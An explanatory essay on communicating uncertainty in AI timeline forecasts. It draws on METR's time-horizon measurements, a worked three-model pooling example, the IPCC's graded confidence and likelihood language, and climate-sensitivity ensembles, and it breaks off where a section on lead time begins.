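# Communicating uncertainty about model structure in AI timeline forecasts: what climate assessment offers

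## What a single probability curve for AI timelines leaves out

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a milestone, a level of ability that the forecaster describes in advance, such as doing all the coding at a software company. Governments and AI companies use timelines to judge how soon they will need new laws or better safety methods. Since nobody knows the date, forecasters usually give a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely they think each possible date is.

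A forecaster can be unsure when AI will reach a milestone because the numbers in a model of AI progress may be off, or because the whole model may be wrong. A single curve combines these two doubts, and readers can't separate them from the curve alone. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has faced the same difficulty for decades. It reports the range that climate models give and, separately, how well the evidence supports that range.

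### Reading a distribution over dates

The easiest way to read such a curve is to pick a date and see how much probability falls on or before it. The median is the date at which that total reaches 50%, so the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to come by then as not. The total is 10% at the 10th percentile and 90% at the 90th, so 80% of the probability lies between those two dates. The most likely date is where the curve peaks, which may not be the median.

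Probability curves for AI timelines can be very lopsided. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In that August forecast, which a November update has since superseded, Eli Lifland's 10th percentile was June 2027, his median January 2030 and his 90th percentile October 2070. The 10th percentile is about two and a half years before the median and the 90th is nearly forty-one years after it, a spread that is lost when the forecast is reported only as "2030".

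The cumulative curve also need not reach 100%. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the milestone never arrives, the curve levels off at 90%, so it has a median but no 95th percentile or average date. Some forecasters instead give dates on the assumption that the milestone does arrive, which makes the dates earlier. Suppose a forecaster puts 45% on arrival by 2040 and 10% on never. If the milestone does arrive, the chance that it arrives by 2040 is 0.45 / 0.90, or 50%, so the median becomes 2040 even though the forecaster's opinion hasn't changed.

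### What METR's time horizon measures

Many AI timelines start from the time horizon measured by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems on software tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks against the clock. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that curve as

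log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human the time t. A more able system has a higher α, while β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). For 80% success the left side is log 4, about 1.39, and the horizon shrinks to 2^((α − 1.39)/β). GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, comes out at 4 minutes on the 50% measure.

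METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works alone for two hours. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

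In early 2025 the best systems had a time horizon of around 110 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026 it was 12 hours. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now manage tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

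That figure is approximate because the human times behind the new tasks are mostly estimates. Long tasks were already a weak spot in January, when METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored roughly 12 hours, but Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is a span of more than three and a half doublings for a single system.

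In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours, a median of 24 and an 80th percentile of 40. The November value of one work week, or about 40 hours, is near the 80th percentile. Even if a forecaster's percentiles are well judged, about one result in five should be above the 80th, so this result is only weak evidence that the curve was wrong.

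A bigger dispute is over how the horizon relates to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and most have a clear test of success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI on real research tasks. At 80% success, the horizons Naam extrapolates from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark figures are converted from a different capability index, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain, but a gap that large would be hard to explain as a conversion error.

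### Wrong numbers and wrong models

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right values of the numbers inside a given model. Structural uncertainty means not knowing which model has the right equations and causes for the process. Both arise in the simplest timeline model, in which the horizon doubles at a fixed pace until it reaches some target length. Today's horizon and the doubling time are parameters, and better measurement can estimate them more precisely. The assumption that the pace stays fixed is part of the model's structure.

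*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), tests how much errors in the parameters matter by rerunning METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the data did not allow a check on whether METR had used stronger people for its harder tasks, which could change it more. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which at five months a doubling shifts the arrival of a milestone by only six months.

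Published date ranges often cover only parameter uncertainty, and sometimes only part of it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and extends it until it reaches a human workday, week, month or year. It repeats the fit 10,000 times on resampled sets of AI models and reports the 5th to 95th percentile of the crossing dates. The paper states that this range reflects only which AI models happen to be in the sample, leaves out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks, and holds only if the trend continues. A reader who sees the range in a slide deck without these caveats may mistake it for the full uncertainty.

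Uncertainty about model structure affects the measurements too. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption, estimated the relation between human time and difficulty from the data, and got better predictions on tasks they had held back from the fit. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Estimating α and β more precisely would not have revealed this, because the error was in the shape of the equation.

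Past data can only partly settle the shape of the trend over time, because curves that fit the data so far can still give very different forecasts. METR compared an exponential trend with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and the exponential fitted the years 2019 to early 2025 much better. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it sees no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, and METR notes that small differences in the data at that stage produce very different ceilings.

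### Unclear milestones and future policy

Two other things widen the spread of published dates, and neither is a doubt about how AI progress works.

One source of uncertainty is an unclear milestone. Forecasters who agree on every fact will still give different dates if one means success in a laboratory and another means wide commercial use. Lifland and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of their earlier, horizon-based method, since nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Naam's factor of 33 is about five doublings. At five months per doubling, "a horizon of one work year on METR's tasks" and "a horizon of one work year on OpenAI's own research" are about two years apart, assuming the two horizons grow at the same pace, which Naam denies. Forecasters can fix much of this problem by defining milestones more precisely.

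A single curve also obscures the effect of policy. If governments might order a one-year pause, a forecaster can include the chance of that in the curve, but the curve then contains a guess about what its own readers will do. A minister deciding on a pause needs to know what happens with and without it, so the two sets of dates belong in separate curves. Lifland and colleagues therefore make their dates conditional on developers going as fast as is technically feasible. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, likewise leaves out any UK government intervention so that officials can test policies against its scenarios.

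### Three models and one set of data

An invented example isolates what remains, the parameters and the structure. It is an illustration and not a forecast.

An AI system has a horizon of 10 hours. The milestone is a horizon of 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 hours, which is ten doublings away and equals about five years of one person's work. In model A, every doubling takes the same time. In model B, each takes 10% less time than the last, perhaps because AI speeds up AI research. In model C, each takes 10% more, perhaps because chips or money run short. In all three models, the first doubling takes d months, where d is equally likely to be any value from 4 to 6.

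The waiting time is the sum of ten doubling times. For B, this is d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) = d × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / 0.1. For C, it is d × (1.1¹⁰ − 1) / 0.1.

| Model | Total for ten doublings | If d = 4 | If d = 5 | If d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, speeding up | 6.51 × d | 26 months | 33 months | 39 months |
| A, steady | 10 × d | 40 months | 50 months | 60 months |
| C, slowing down | 15.94 × d | 64 months | 80 months | 96 months |

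Each row covers a range of dates because the parameter d is uncertain. Uncertainty about the model's structure is uncertainty about which row to use. The ranges do not overlap. All the dates in B come before those in A, and all the dates in A come before those in C.

The usual way to get one curve from several models is to give each model a weight, with the weights adding up to 100%, and add the weighted curves together. This is called pooling, and the result is a pooled distribution.

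With equal weights, A and B each contribute a third of the probability, and all of B's third falls by month 39. The total reaches one half after another sixth, which is half of A's third. A's third is spread evenly from month 40 to month 60, so the median is 50 months.

With 60% on model B and 20% on each of the others, the median falls within B's range. It is reached after 50 of B's 60 points, or five sixths of the way through the range, at 26.1 + 5/6 × 13.0 = 36.9 months. With 60% on model C instead, A and B together account for 40 points by month 60. The remaining 10 points are one sixth of C's 60, so the median is 63.7 + 1/6 × 31.9, or about 69 months.

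| Weights | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on B, 20% each on A and C | 28 months | 37 months | 80 months |
| One third each | 30 months | 50 months | 86 months |
| 60% on C, 20% each on A and B | 33 months | 69 months | 90 months |

The median has moved by 32 months only because somebody trusts one model more than before, with no change in the data. The outer percentiles have hardly moved, so a reader who checks only the width of the range would not notice the shift.

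The equal-weight forecast is "50 months, probably between 30 and 86", but 50 months is possible only under model A. The milestone arrives at least 11 months earlier if B is right and at least 13 months later if C is right. Someone who hears only the summary will picture a forecaster who leans towards 50 and allows for some slack. The milestone also arrives in all three models. Adding a fourth model in which progress stops short of it, with a weight of 10% and 30% for each of the others, moves the median only to 53 months but leaves the 95th percentile undefined.

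With equal weights, structural disagreement between the models accounts for roughly 90% of the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The variance between the models is about 378 square months, and the variance within them is about 44. Measuring d perfectly would remove only the variance within the models. If d turned out to be exactly 5 months, the forecaster would be left with three dates, at 33, 50 and 80 months, and the median would depend on the weights even more than before. Putting 60% on B would give a median of 33 months, and putting 60% on C would give 80.

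Evidence on whether the doublings are getting shorter or longer would help, but it comes late. With d at 5 months, the second doubling takes 5 months in A, 4.5 in B and 5.5 in C. To tell them apart, a forecaster has to time a doubling to within about two weeks, using horizons as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6. This is hard but not hopeless, because errors that affect every system alike cancel out when one measures growth. The difference is plain by the tenth doubling, which takes 5 months in A, 1.9 in B and 11.8 in C, but the milestone has arrived by then.

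## How the IPCC grades evidence, agreement and confidence

The median in the three-model example depended on weights that the data couldn't determine. IPCC authors often face the same problem, because they mostly assess other researchers' published work, and those researchers may disagree about which model is right. Since 2010, IPCC authors have worked from a few pages of instructions, the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). A team of authors first grades the support for a finding before deciding whether it is good enough for a probability.

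### Evidence and agreement

The team grades the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type (theory, observations, model runs, expert judgement), amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when it comes from several consistent, independent lines of good research. The team then grades agreement across the research literature, not just among its own members, as low, medium or high.

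A finding's grades for evidence and agreement can differ. If ten studies reach the same number but all use the same dataset and method, agreement is high but the evidence is limited. A well-measured trend with two rival explanations has robust evidence but low agreement.

Three grades of each make nine combinations, and Mastrandrea and colleagues give explicit rules for six of them.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
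|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability |
| Medium agreement | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability if possible |
| Low agreement | Grades only | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability if possible |

"Grades only" means the team writes only "limited evidence, low agreement". In the three cells without a rule, including the middle one, teams have to use their own judgement.

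Confidence combines the two grades in one term, with five levels from very low to very high. It rises with evidence and with agreement, but no formula sets the level, so two teams could start from the same grades and choose different levels. "High confidence" describes how well the evidence supports a finding, and readers can't convert it into a probability, such as an 80% chance that the finding is true. Teams should publish low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern, and should explain why.

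Every key finding must have a traceable account, a passage in the chapter where the team describes the evidence, how it reconciled conflicting results and what it assumed. An outsider who doubts a grade can then see which step to dispute.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise teams on how to reach their judgements. Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and they stick too closely to numbers from earlier reports. One remedy is for members to write down their own assessments of the uncertainty before the discussion starts. Otherwise the group may neglect important views and settle on too narrow a range. The team doesn't have to publish these first assessments, so readers of the finished report may not know how far apart the members started.

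### Likelihood words and the ladder from A to F

When a team can quantify the uncertainty, it may use a fixed set of likelihood words.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so "likely" means a probability of at least about 66%, and an outcome with a 95% chance is both likely and very likely. If the team has enough information, it should give numbers or the full probability distribution instead of a word. It should never use "about as likely as not" to mean that it doesn't know. A probability between 33% and 66% is a claim that needs support, and a team that lacks it should say that the evidence is weak.

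How precise a team may be depends on six criteria, lettered A to F, which work like the rungs of a ladder.

| Rung | What the team can establish | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, or the processes behind it are poorly known or impossible to measure | Grades for evidence and agreement, without a confidence level |
| B | Whether the quantity is positive or negative, but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise the grades |
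| C | An order of magnitude | The same, plus confidence in any assumption that matters a lot |
| D | A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| E | A probability for an event or a range of outcomes | That probability, if confidence is high or very high |
| F | A full distribution, or a set of distributions | The curves or their percentiles, if confidence is high or very high |

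The condition on the top two rungs matters most for AI timelines. A team should publish a full distribution only when it has high or very high confidence in that distribution. It then doesn't need to state the confidence level, so a probability given without one in an IPCC report implies high or very high confidence, which readers who don't know the rule will miss.

On rungs D, E and F, the team also has to estimate the role of structural uncertainty. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate it when they only partly understand a system or when there are competing ways of describing it. They give no method for making the estimate, so each team has to work out the hardest part of the job itself.

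If a team had only the three invented models and no grounds for choosing between them, it could hardly claim high confidence in the pooled curve with its median of 50 months. It would have to move down to rung D and drop the median. It could then report a range of 26 to 96 months with a confidence level, and explain that the fastest and slowest models set the two ends.

Under the instructions, teams should describe the tails of a distribution as well as its central range, in words if they can't do it in numbers, because risk depends on both the probability of an outcome and its severity. Teams should also grade a cause separately from its effect, since they may be uncertain whether an event will happen but quite certain what would follow if it did.

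### Grading one finding

In the physical science volume of the Fifth Assessment Report (2013), the IPCC team estimated that greenhouse gases warmed the planet's surface by 0.5°C to 1.3°C between 1951 and 2010, and called this range "likely". *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) traces how the team arrived at that word.

The evidence came from two studies that compared observed temperatures with several climate models. Each study gave a 5–95% range, and the team took the smallest range, to one decimal place, that covered both. On the IPCC's scale, a 90% range would normally be rated "very likely", but the team lowered the rating to "likely" to allow for remaining sources of uncertainty.

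One of those sources was in the equation. Both studies started from a regression of the form

Y = Σ βᵢXᵢ + v_Y

where Y is the observed temperature record, Xᵢ is the effect of one cause, such as greenhouse gases, βᵢ is the strength of that effect and v_Y is the climate's natural variability. This treats each Xᵢ as known, when in fact researchers have to estimate it, usually with climate models. Both studies therefore added an error term for each cause:

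Y = Σ βᵢ(Xᵢ + v_Xᵢ) + v_Y

Someone then has to estimate the size of these errors. No method for doing so is perfect, and the two studies used different ones.

Under the 2010 rules, this finding is on rung D, a range with a likelihood attached. It has no stated confidence level, which implies high or very high confidence. To account for doubt about the statistical models, the team lowered the likelihood from "very likely" to "likely", which raised the probability that the true value is outside the range from at most 10% to as much as a third. The team based this change on its judgment that the studies somewhat understated their uncertainty, not on a calculation. An outsider can check this because the chapter contains the traceable account.

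The team could have kept "very likely" and attached a lower confidence level instead. Dethier suggests that a team should lower the likelihood if it is fairly sure that the missing uncertainty would weaken the finding, and qualify the finding with a confidence level if it can't tell which way the uncertainty would push the result. IPCC teams don't apply this rule consistently.

### From the Third Assessment Report to the Seventh

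The IPCC divides its work among three groups. Working Group I covers physical science, Group II covers the effects of climate change, and Group III covers ways of limiting it. *Uncertainty* (2022), a history of the IPCC's wording, dates the first attempt at common guidance to the Third Assessment Report of 2001, though Working Group III didn't adopt it.

All three working groups used graded language in the Fourth Report of 2007, but in different ways. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, Working Group I mostly used likelihood, II mixed confidence with likelihood, and III used only evidence and agreement. Confidence was still a numerical scale, so an author could use it to put a number on a vague claim.

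In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's methods. It recommended that IPCC authors stop using the confidence scale to give subjective probabilities for ill-defined outcomes, and explain how they arrived at their ratings. The 2010 instructions removed the numbers from the confidence scale, kept them for likelihood, and made the grades for evidence and agreement the basis of every key finding.

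The Sixth Report (2021–2023) used the same 2010 instructions with slight elaborations. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, points out that the IPCC had left the framework unchanged despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. The IPCC began its seventh cycle in July 2023. It isn't yet clear whether the Seventh Report will use the 2010 instructions, or when it will appear. *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (Carbon Brief, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 governments agreed a budget for 2027 but again put off a decision on the publication dates.

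### What "very unlikely, with medium confidence" means

The main complaint about the system is that nobody has told authors or readers how confidence and likelihood combine. For example, the Fifth Report stated with high confidence that climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, was likely between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, and with medium confidence that it was very unlikely to be above 6°C. The second statement gives a probability with only medium confidence, which strains the rule that a probability needs high confidence.

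The two statements are also hard to reconcile. If at least 66% of the probability lies between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, then at most 34% lies outside that range, including everything above 6°C. That limit follows by arithmetic from a high-confidence finding, so it should have high confidence too. Yet the IPCC gave its own statement about values above 6°C only medium confidence. A reader can't tell whether the science of these extreme values is good or middling.

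IPCC authors disagree about what "confidence" and "likelihood" mean. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier interviews in which some authors treated the two as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a separate judgement on the quality of the likelihood estimate.

Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill have proposed assigning confidence to a probability statement, such as "the chance is below 10%", rather than to the outcome itself. A team can then make a precise statement with medium confidence and a vaguer one about the same outcome with high confidence, without contradicting itself.

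To get these statements, the team collects the probability distributions it considers possible and sorts them by plausibility. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of the proposal, repeats an example from Helgeson, Bradley and Hill in which the most plausible group contains two curves for climate sensitivity. One gives almost no probability to values above 6°C and the other gives just under 10%, so the team can write "very unlikely, medium confidence". To make a high-confidence statement, the team adds the three next most plausible curves, and its range must cover the lowest and highest probabilities from all five. Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so the range either widens or stays the same as the team demands more confidence.

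To see how this affects a forecast, suppose the three AI models are used to predict whether the milestone arrives within 50 months. It always does under model B, half the time under model A and never under model C. The pairing of confidence levels with sets of weights in this table is invented for the example.

| Weights the team considers | Chance of arrival within 50 months | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
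| One third on each model | 50% | Medium |
| Also 60% on B or on C, with 20% on each of the others | 30–70% | High |
| Any weights at all | 0–100% | Very high |

Users can now see how much of the forecast's precision depends on trusting the equal weights. The bottom row is useless, even though it is certain to be right about the three models.

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC couldn't use this scheme because it isn't clear what the curves represent. The planet has one climate sensitivity, and the published curves describe what scientists don't know about it. If the curves were instead candidates for a true physical chance, confidence could mean the probability that the right candidate is in the set, and the scheme would be coherent.

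Each curve might instead represent a reasonable belief based on all the evidence, with the curves differing only in their starting assumptions. Very few such curves exist. Researchers have studied climate sensitivity in probabilistic terms for unusually long, but even there they have made few attempts to combine all the evidence into one distribution. No one has found a principled way to rank such curves by plausibility, either. Helgeson, Bradley and Hill describe confidence as something like the weight of the evidence, but if every curve is based on all the evidence, a larger set of curves has no more evidence behind it than a smaller one.

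In practice, a team would probably take its curves from published studies, most of which use only part of the evidence. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* treats such a curve as a partial result that nobody holds as an overall view. Ranking these curves would then give ranges that don't represent the probability of anything, so scientists should combine the evidence instead.

This last objection is convincing for climate sensitivity but weaker where every curve comes from a complete model of the process. Each row of the AI table uses all three models, so it contains no fragments. The ranking problem remains, though. The scheme makes the choice of weights visible but can't justify it. The team had no particular reason to stop the high-confidence row at 60%. If it also allowed 80% on B or on C, with 10% on each of the others, the range would grow from 30–70% to 15–85%.

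Katharine Mach and colleagues go further and propose dropping the confidence scale entirely. That would end the confusion over how the scales combine, but two findings with the same likelihood would then look equally solid even if one rested on decades of research and the other on a handful of studies.

Dethier objects that IPCC teams take their likelihoods from both classical and Bayesian statistics. A classical 90% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value 90% of the time in the long run. A Bayesian 90% credible interval contains 90% of the probability after the analyst has updated some starting assumptions on the data. Treating one kind of interval as the other is a well-known fallacy.

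The Sixth Report combined Bayesian and classical estimates of the warming that humans caused up to 2010–2019. A Bayesian study gave 0.89–1.17°C, a classical study 0.92–1.30°C and a third study 0.94–1.22°C. The report took the smallest range in tenths of a degree that covered all three, 0.8–1.3°C, and called it "likely", though the word here describes neither a long-run frequency nor anyone's degree of belief.

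On Dethier's "thin" reading, a likelihood is a score between 0 and 1 for how compatible a claim is with the evidence, according to the best method available. This lets the IPCC summarise studies that use different statistical methods without deciding which methods are right. But a reader can't always treat a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance in a cost-benefit calculation. Dethier's account fits what the teams did better than either standard interpretation, but it also means that the plain percentages in the likelihood table imply more than some of the findings can support.

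### How authors and readers understand the words

Kause and colleagues tested whether IPCC authors interpret the terms as the 2010 instructions define them. In 2018 they sent an online survey to experts working on the Sixth Report and its special reports. The 346 people who followed the link could skip questions, so the number of answers varied. Among physical scientists, 87% called themselves familiar or very familiar with the instructions and 81% said they followed them always or very frequently, compared with 64% and 53% of social scientists.

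The survey asked authors what confidence level they would assign to seven of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement. They generally gave higher levels for better evidence and more agreement, with slightly more weight on evidence. One of the few firm rules on the grid is to give no confidence level when evidence and agreement are both low, but only 12% of the authors who answered declined to give one in that case.

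Authors then wrote down a probability range for "likely" and "very unlikely", each with high or medium confidence, shown both as bare terms and in sentences from IPCC reports. Kause and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if it fell within the official range.

| Term (official range) | Accurate with "high confidence" | Accurate with "medium confidence" |
|---|---|---|
| Likely (66–100%) | 50% | 18% |
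| Very unlikely (0–10%) | 42% | 20% |

When confidence was only medium, authors moved both ends of their ranges towards 50%. They let confidence change the probability, although the official ranges are the same at every confidence level. Even with high confidence, at least half the answers missed the official range. The average range for "likely" was about 25 percentage points wide, compared with 34 in the table, and the average for "very unlikely" was about 16 points wide, compared with 10.

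The authors' adjustment for medium confidence isn't unreasonable. Under nested sets, someone who hears a precise claim with medium confidence and wants to be surer should widen the range. Kause and colleagues see a conflict with Helgeson, Bradley and Hill because the wider ranges in the survey were less accurate. But the survey measured accuracy against the IPCC's table, not against true values in the climate. The result shows that authors interpret the terms differently, but it doesn't show which interpretation is best.

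Governments also read the words closely, because they approve each report's summary sentence by sentence. *Uncertainty* describes how Saudi Arabia's delegates objected at the 2021 approval session to "unequivocally", and to "dominant" on the grounds that it wasn't one of the IPCC's defined terms. Germany's delegates, by contrast, asked why authors had attached a likelihood to something they could state as fact. The fixed vocabulary gave both sides something specific to argue about, and gave delegates who wanted to slow the meeting a respectable way to do so.

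Most other readers have never seen the table. David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public in several countries to turn the IPCC's likelihood words into numbers. According to Kause and colleagues' summary of this research, people agreed less about a word in an IPCC sentence than about the same word on its own, and they tended to interpret it in line with what they already believed. Their numbers also tended towards the middle of the scale, so "very likely" could come across as weaker than the IPCC intended.

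Printing the numerical range next to the word each time, as in "very likely (90–100%)", reduces these problems, because readers easily forget a definition given elsewhere in the report. Kause and colleagues recommend this format, although their example, "very likely (66–100%)", gives the range for "likely". The InterAcademy Council had asked for numbers alongside the words in 2010, and the IPCC responded by promising to display the definitions more often and encouraging authors to give percentiles where they could.

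## Climate sensitivity: separating parameter spread from disagreement between models

The 2010 instructions give no method for estimating structural uncertainty, but researchers who study climate sensitivity have worked on this for decades. They vary the parameters within one model and, separately, compare different models. Both experiments use full simulations of the atmosphere, and researchers can check the results against the real atmosphere.

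### From energy balance to temperature

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the global average temperature if carbon dioxide doubles and stays at that level. Nobody can observe it directly, because carbon dioxide hasn't doubled yet and the oceans take centuries to catch up. Researchers infer it from the planet's energy budget. The simplest equation for that budget, as Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, write it, is

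ΔN = ΔF + λΔT

where ΔF is the extra energy that the added carbon dioxide traps, ΔT is the warming, and ΔN is the imbalance that remains between the energy coming in and the energy going out. The feedback parameter λ measures how strongly warming pushes the planet back towards balance. It is negative because a warmer planet sends more energy to space. Once the planet is in balance again, ΔN is zero and the sensitivity is S = −F/λ, where F is about 4 watts per square metre for doubled carbon dioxide.

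With λ at −1.30, the sensitivity is 3.1°C. Most of the uncertainty comes from λ, and most of the uncertainty in λ comes from clouds. Because λ is in the denominator, equal errors in either direction have unequal effects. If the feedback is 0.44 stronger, the sensitivity falls by 0.8°C to 2.3°C, but if the feedback is 0.44 weaker, the sensitivity rises by 1.6°C to 4.7°C. This asymmetry is one reason high values have been so hard to rule out.

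### Varying the settings of one model

A general circulation model simulates the atmosphere on a grid. In one version of the British Met Office's model, a grid box spans 3.75° of longitude and 2.5° of latitude, or hundreds of kilometres. Individual clouds are far too small to simulate at that scale, so modellers use formulas for the average effect of the clouds in a box. These formulas contain numbers that observations constrain only loosely, such as the speed at which ice falls.

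A perturbed-parameter ensemble is a set of runs of one model with different parameter values. The equations stay the same, so differences in sensitivity come from the parameters. James Murphy and colleagues published an early one in 2004, with 53 versions of the Met Office model. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), they changed 29 parameters one at a time and assumed that the effects could be added together, with a simple allowance for interactions. Their 5–95% range for sensitivity was 2.4–5.4°C when they gave more weight to versions that matched today's climate, and 1.9–5.3°C when they weighted all versions equally.

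Stainforth, Aina and colleagues (2005), in *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response*, changed several parameters at once. That takes far more computing, so they asked the public to run the model on home computers, and over 90,000 people in more than 140 countries signed up. The published analysis used 2,578 simulations covering six parameters for clouds and rain. Five parameters had three possible values and one had two, allowing 486 combinations.

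Each simulation had three phases of 15 model years. The first calibrated the flow of heat in a simplified ocean, the second ran the climate without extra carbon dioxide, and the third doubled it. Fifteen years is too short for the climate to settle, so the team fitted the curve

ΔT(t) = S × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

to the warming in the third phase, where τ is the response time, and read off the final value S. After removing unstable runs and averaging runs that differed only in their starting conditions, they had 414 versions of the model. Six of those cooled because of a known fault in the simplified ocean, and the team left them out too.

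The remaining versions had sensitivities from 1.9°C to 11.5°C. Most were near 3.4°C, the value for the standard settings, but 4.2% were above 8°C. The team tried to reject the extreme versions by comparing their simulations of today's climate with observations of temperature, pressure, rainfall and heat flow. It couldn't, because every version matched the observations about as well as the leading models from other groups did.

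Those percentages are not probabilities, because the parameter values were plausible highs and lows that model developers had suggested, a choice the team calls "relatively arbitrary". Without the runs that changed one parameter, which governs how clouds mix with the surrounding air, no version had a sensitivity above 8°C. Stainforth and colleagues therefore declined to publish a probability curve. They also found that adding up single-parameter effects systematically underestimated the sensitivity when several parameters changed together. This is a problem for Murphy's ensemble, which relied on a version of that method.

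Other researchers did turn the same runs into probability ranges by using features of today's climate to decide which versions to believe. The Fourth Report gives two of these ranges. All the ranges in this table come from versions of a single climate model.

| Ensemble and method | Range of sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Murphy's team, with more weight on versions that match today's climate | 2.4–5.4°C (5–95%) |
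| Murphy's team, with equal weights | 1.9–5.3°C (5–95%) |
| Stainforth's team, all versions | 1.9–11.5°C (lowest to highest) |
| The same runs, constrained by several features of today's climate | 2.2–6.8°C (5–95%) |
| The same runs, constrained by the size of the seasonal cycle | 1.5–6.4°C (5–95%) |

The last method works because most of the high-sensitivity versions exaggerate the difference between summer and winter, a fault that a broad comparison missed. Even so, the upper end varies by more than a degree between methods, and the IPCC points out that none of these curves allows for errors in the model's structure. An analyst can isolate parameter uncertainty this way, but its estimated size depends on which parameters they vary, how far they vary them, and how they judge the results.

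### Comparing models from different groups

A multi-model ensemble compares models built by different research groups. The main ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which climate centres around the world run the same experiments on their own models. The IPCC's Fifth Report used results from the fifth round, CMIP5, and the Sixth used results from CMIP6. The Met Office's *Global warming unlikely to be small* gives the sensitivities of the CMIP6 models as 1.8–5.6°C.

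That spread includes both structural and parameter uncertainty, because each group chooses its own equations and its own parameter values. To separate the two, every group would have to run a perturbed-parameter ensemble on its model. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) note in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* that too few models have such runs. The term "model uncertainty", as climate researchers use it, therefore covers structural uncertainty plus an unknown amount of parameter uncertainty.

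If CMIP fully covered both parameter spread and disagreement between models, its range would be at least as wide as that of any single model. Instead, it is much narrower than the range from Stainforth's runs. Some of those runs were probably unrealistic, as the seasonal cycle suggests, but the CMIP range is also narrower because each centre submits the version it considers best. A centre that found a version with a sensitivity of 10°C would be unlikely to submit it.

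### How the sources of spread change with lead time

Temperature projections add two more sources of spread. Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing how much greenhouse gas people will emit. Natural variability is fluctuation that would occur even without those emissions, such as a run of warm years. *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) used 15 models and three emissions scenarios to estimate how much each source contributes.

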